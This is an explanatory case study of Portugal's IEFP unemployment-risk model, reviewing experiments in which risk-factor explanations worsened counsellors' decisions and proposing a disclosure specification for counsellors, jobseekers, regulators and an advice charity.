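The system at Portugal's national employment agency, the IEFP, is a good example because researchers have published so much about it. When people register for unemployment benefit, a counsellor must assess their risk of long-term unemployment. The new model kept the three risk categories the agency already used. According to *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal*, a page from DSSG, a data science fellowship that worked on the project, the model was meant to identify people at high risk better and use the agency's resources more efficiently.

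Counsellors saw the factors behind each rating and officials saw a bias audit, but the developers did not consider the people the system rated. Drawing on *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020), Bell and colleagues state that the factors raised counsellors' confidence but somewhat worsened their decisions. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by an overlapping team, describes the effect on confidence as small and positive, and the effect on decision quality as "negligible".

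The detailed numbers come from two further papers on the field experiment. They don't name the agency, but the counsellors' screens are in Portuguese, and one paper refers readers to Zejnilović and colleagues for a fuller description. The experiment ran at six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. At three of them, 79 counsellors saw the rating, a risk score and six factors that had influenced it. At the other three, 77 saw only the rating and the score. All the counsellors could replace the rating with their own, and they then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers checked which jobseekers had stayed unemployed.

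Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated high risk. Their results depend on a disagreement about college education. The model tended to treat it as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors believed the opposite and often lowered graduates' ratings.

- When education was not among the six factors, counsellors who saw the factors were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who didn't.
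- When it was among them, the gap grew by another 10.4 points, to 13.9.
- Most of the damage came when counsellors overrode the model. Adding up the estimates, the factors made these overrides about 19 points less accurate when education was on the list.

A counsellor can only override a high rating by lowering it. A mistaken override therefore means that someone stayed out of work for a year after a counsellor decided they weren't at high risk, and may have missed out on help.

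With education on the list, counsellors became about a sixth of a point more confident when they kept the model's rating and slightly less confident when they overrode it. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) found that the factors raised confidence most when they matched what counsellors already believed. The factors added 0.28 points in cases where at least four matched, compared with cases where none did. The gain fell to 0.03 when the comparison group included cases with one or two matches.

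These results are compatible. The large losses occurred among high ratings with education on the list, so the average over all ratings could still be close to zero. With three centres on each side, local differences could account for some of the 3.5-point gap, though they explain the result for education less well, because they would have to affect graduates in particular. The follow-up also covered the first year of the pandemic, when counsellors' experience of who finds work may have been a worse guide than usual. The experiment shows that this list didn't serve its main purpose of helping these counsellors judge who was at high risk, but it doesn't show that factor lists always mislead people.

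### A new specification for the agency

Suppose the agency were preparing to use the same system today and began by identifying its stakeholders. Tracing one rating from registration to its effects, it would find the counsellor, the unemployed person and the officials who decide whether to keep the system. It would also list the data protection authority, which can investigate the system, and an advice charity, which may hear from people who didn't get help. In the two-part table, an asterisk marks a fact from the published accounts. Everything else is invented for this example, including the judgement that a particular law applies.

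| Row | Recipient | Purpose | Question | Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counsellors* | Keep or replace the rating* | Whom does the system often misjudge? | Error rates for large groups, such as graduates |
| 2 | Counsellors* | Improve their own judgement | Were my earlier overrides right? | Each counsellor's past assessments, beside what happened |
| 3 | Counsellors* | Understand a rating* | Why did this person get it? | Six factors* (**cut**) |
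| 4 | Unemployed people | Decide whether to ask for a new assessment | What is my rating, and what does it affect? | The system's rating, the counsellor's final one, and the help they lead to |
| 5 | Unemployed people | Correct a mistake | Does the agency have my details right? | The facts the system used about them (**added**) |
| 6 | Unemployed people | Ask for a new assessment | Whom do I ask, by when, and with what evidence? | A contact, a time limit and examples of useful evidence |
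| 7 | Agency officials* | Continue, change or stop the system | Is it fair, and does help reach people at risk? | Bias audit*, extended to counsellors' decisions and the help people got |
| 8 | Data protection authority | Decide whether to investigate | Is rating people in this way necessary and proportionate? | The data protection impact assessment |
| 9 | Data protection authority | Check the agency's account | Does the system do what the documents describe? | Code, settings and a sample of cases (**in confidence**) |
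| 10 | Advice charity | Choose which clients to contact | Who is wrongly rated low? | Share of low-rated people still out of work after a year, by group and region |

| Row | Legal basis | Limit | Form of access | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Act, Article 13, in part | Combine small groups | Training, and a page in the tool | Counsellors who have the rates assess people more accurately than those who don't |
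| 2 | Voluntary | Data about staff | Private, once a year | Overrides are more accurate the following year |
| 3 | None for this screen | None | Off the screen, kept on file | Failed: accuracy fell by 3.5 to 13.9 points for high ratings* |
| 4 | AI Act, Article 26(11), for the notice; the rest is voluntary | None | At the interview, with a written copy | Eight in ten people can say what the rating affects |
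| 5 | GDPR, Article 15, on request | Other people's data | With the written copy | Eight in ten find a planted mistake |
| 6 | Voluntary | None | With the written copy | People ask in time, and with evidence the agency can use |
| 7 | AI Act, Article 27, in part | Combine small groups | Report to officials; summary published | Officials can name a result that would make them stop |
| 8 | GDPR, Articles 35 and 58 | None for the authority | On request; summary published | The authority can decide without asking for missing parts |
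| 9 | GDPR, Article 58 | Other people's data; security | In confidence | Its staff can reproduce the ratings in the sample |
| 10 | Voluntary | Combine small groups | Published | The charity can say which clients to contact |

The AI Act entries are written for a system on the Act's high-risk list, which includes systems that help decide who gets essential public services. A rating system that influences who gets training probably qualifies. Eight in ten is a judgement, and the agency should set its own figure before it sees any results.

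### What counsellors and officials need

Counsellors have to decide when to trust the system and when to trust their own judgement. During the experiment they had no basis for deciding because, as Wan and colleagues note, they got no feedback on whether their assessments were right. A counsellor who lowers a graduate's rating and never hears from that person again will probably keep lowering graduates' ratings. Telling counsellors the outcomes, both overall and for their own cases, addresses this directly, although they would have to wait a year to learn whether someone had been unemployed for that long.

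The error rates need careful reading. If the agency gives someone extra help because the system rated them high risk, and they find a job, the rating will look wrong even if it was right. The agency can reduce this problem by comparing people with the same rating who got different amounts of help. Low ratings are easier to check because they lead to less help, so if someone rated low is still out of work a year later, that is fairly good evidence of a mistake.

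The officials' bias audit was a reasonable start, but counsellors make the final assessment, so an audit of the algorithm alone misses the decisions that determine who gets help. In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues recommend extending audits to the decisions people make after seeing a prediction. In an experiment elsewhere, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, so that they would put more effort into those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers instead put more effort into people who were likely to find work soon, who then found it even sooner, and an audit of the predictions alone would not have detected this.

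### The item added for unemployed people

The new specification gives the people whom the system rates three items, and the most important addition is the list of recorded facts. The model used 95 inputs, 89 of them about the person, including education, age, earlier registrations and the reason for leaving the last job. Some of these are easy to get wrong. For example, if a clerk recorded that a contract had ended when the person and the employer had agreed to part, the model would probably underestimate the risk, and only the person would notice the error.

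They don't need all 89 facts at once, so the written copy could show the ten or so that made the most difference and explain how to get the rest. Before choosing them, the agency should combine closely related inputs. Wan and colleagues explain that SHAP, the technique that picks the factors, gives an input a smaller value when the model also contains a closely related one. The agency's data included both age and age bands, so each could look minor even if age mattered a great deal to a 60-year-old's rating.

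The person should see both the system's rating and the counsellor's final assessment. If the system rated a graduate high risk and the counsellor rated them low risk, the graduate has an unusually good reason to ask for a review, but couldn't know that from the final assessment alone.

Telling people their ratings could also do harm. Someone who hears that they are at high risk of long-term unemployment might lose heart and apply for fewer jobs. This is a reason to give the rating in the interview, where the counsellor can explain that a high rating brings extra help, and to check whether people who learn of a high rating search less. The risk doesn't justify keeping ratings secret, because people with a wrongly low rating would then have no chance to object.

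### The item cut from the counsellors' screen

The analyst cuts the six factors. They were meant to help counsellors make better assessments and, judging by the experiment, they don't, so they fail the first rule even though they have a recipient and an intended purpose. The AI Act requires instructions that let the agency interpret the system's output, but it doesn't require six factors on every screen. The analyst records the failed test so that nobody later restores the item because it seems helpful.

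The developers might object that the experiment measured only the accuracy of the assessments, while counsellors could also use the factors, according to Bell and colleagues, to advise people on how to lower their risk. Wan and colleagues suggested telling counsellors how the developers trained the model and why it might link college education with higher risk, rather than removing explanations. A revised list with that background might well pass the test, and the agency could try it at a few centres. Until then the factors should stay on file, because someone who asks for an explanation of a decision may be entitled to them.

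### The item given only in confidence

The data protection authority could begin with the agency's impact assessment, which should show that rating people is necessary and proportionate. Copenhagen Business School warns that governments mostly ignore the need for such assessments, and that profiling systems risk being shut down as a result, as happened in Austria in 2020.

An assessment describes the system as its writers understand it. *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment* (Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues) examined a similar system in Denmark and found that its formal documentation diverged from the code used to tune the model. An authority that read only the documents would have missed this. The authority therefore needs the code, the settings and enough real cases to check whether it can reproduce the ratings.

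The agency can't publish these, because the cases contain details of people's work history and benefits. It could replace names and numbers with codes, as it did for the researchers, but someone with an unusual career might still be recognisable from the other details. The agency can share the cases with an authority whose staff have a duty of secrecy. The public can then get a short statement that the authority has compared the code with the documents, with the date and the version it examined.

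### What an advice charity can do with the figures

The advice charity in the specification has a real counterpart in EAPN Portugal, part of a European network of anti-poverty organisations. EAPN Portugal was a partner in the project from the start, and DSSG expected its knowledge to be invaluable when the agency put the recommendations into practice. An organisation like this could also receive disclosures on behalf of unemployed people.

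Intermediaries already pass on this sort of information. In an April 2025 bulletin, the trade union confederation CGTP (2025) repeated some of the factors that the agency links most strongly with long-term unemployment, such as being over 60. Members can learn something about their own risk from this, but not whether the agency is likely to underestimate it. If the charity knew that many people in one region stayed out of work after being rated low risk, it could urge its clients there to ask for a new assessment.

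The agency has no legal duty to publish these figures, and other agencies set a poor example. *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed* (Gallagher and Griffin, 2023) reviewed how accuracy is reported for similar systems and found that little is known about it. The agency would have to calculate most of the figures for its counsellors and officials anyway, so publishing them would take little extra work.

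### Needs the agency can't meet

Two needs have no item, and the second rule requires the analyst to write them down.

| Recipient | Question | Why it is unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Which training would help me find work sooner? | Nobody knows yet |
| Counsellors | Why does a college education raise the risk? | The model finds patterns, not causes |

The unemployed person probably cares most about what will help them, and the factors behind the rating don't answer that question. The model rated people as more at risk if they had been out of work for longer or were older, but neither fact shows which course to take. DSSG's *Matching jobseekers with interventions to improve employment outcomes in Portugal*, a page about another project with the same agency, describes counsellors choosing from a long list in little time, based on past experience, with little if any understanding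 of each option's effects. The disclosure should therefore say that the rating can't show people what will help them.

The agency has a better chance of answering the counsellors' question. For example, its analysts could check whether graduates wait longer for a suitable job, or whether those who register with the agency differ from those who find work without it. The answer would help counsellors decide whether their own experience or the model is more reliable for graduates.

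### When to reopen the specification

Some changes affect only the contents of a row. If the agency retrains the model, it has to recalculate the error rates and change the version number, but the recipients still have the same questions. Other changes can add recipients or questions, and then the analyst has to go back to the list of stakeholders.

A new use is the clearest case. If the agency built a system to match people with training, as the other project proposed, unemployed people would want to know which courses it had ruled out for them, and training providers would want to know why it sent them fewer students. If the agency used the existing ratings to decide whose job search to monitor more closely, a high rating could become a burden, giving people reason to contest high ratings as well as low ones, and perhaps to hide facts from the agency.

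A new law or judgment can turn a voluntary item into a legal minimum. The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will do this when they take effect. Before then, a court might decide that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply because counsellors follow the ratings so closely. The agency should note beside each legal basis the date somebody last checked it.

Complaints that the disclosure couldn't answer are the best evidence of a gap in it. Counsellors and the charity could keep a shared list, without names, of questions they had to refer elsewhere. One odd question may not matter, but if five people in three months ask whether a low rating will affect their benefits, the specification needs another row. The agency should also look into a lack of complaints. If nobody asks for a new assessment in a year, the ratings may all be right, but more likely people didn't read the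 written copy or didn't think asking would help. The charity could find out by phoning twenty people with low ratings who are still looking for work and have agreed to a call.
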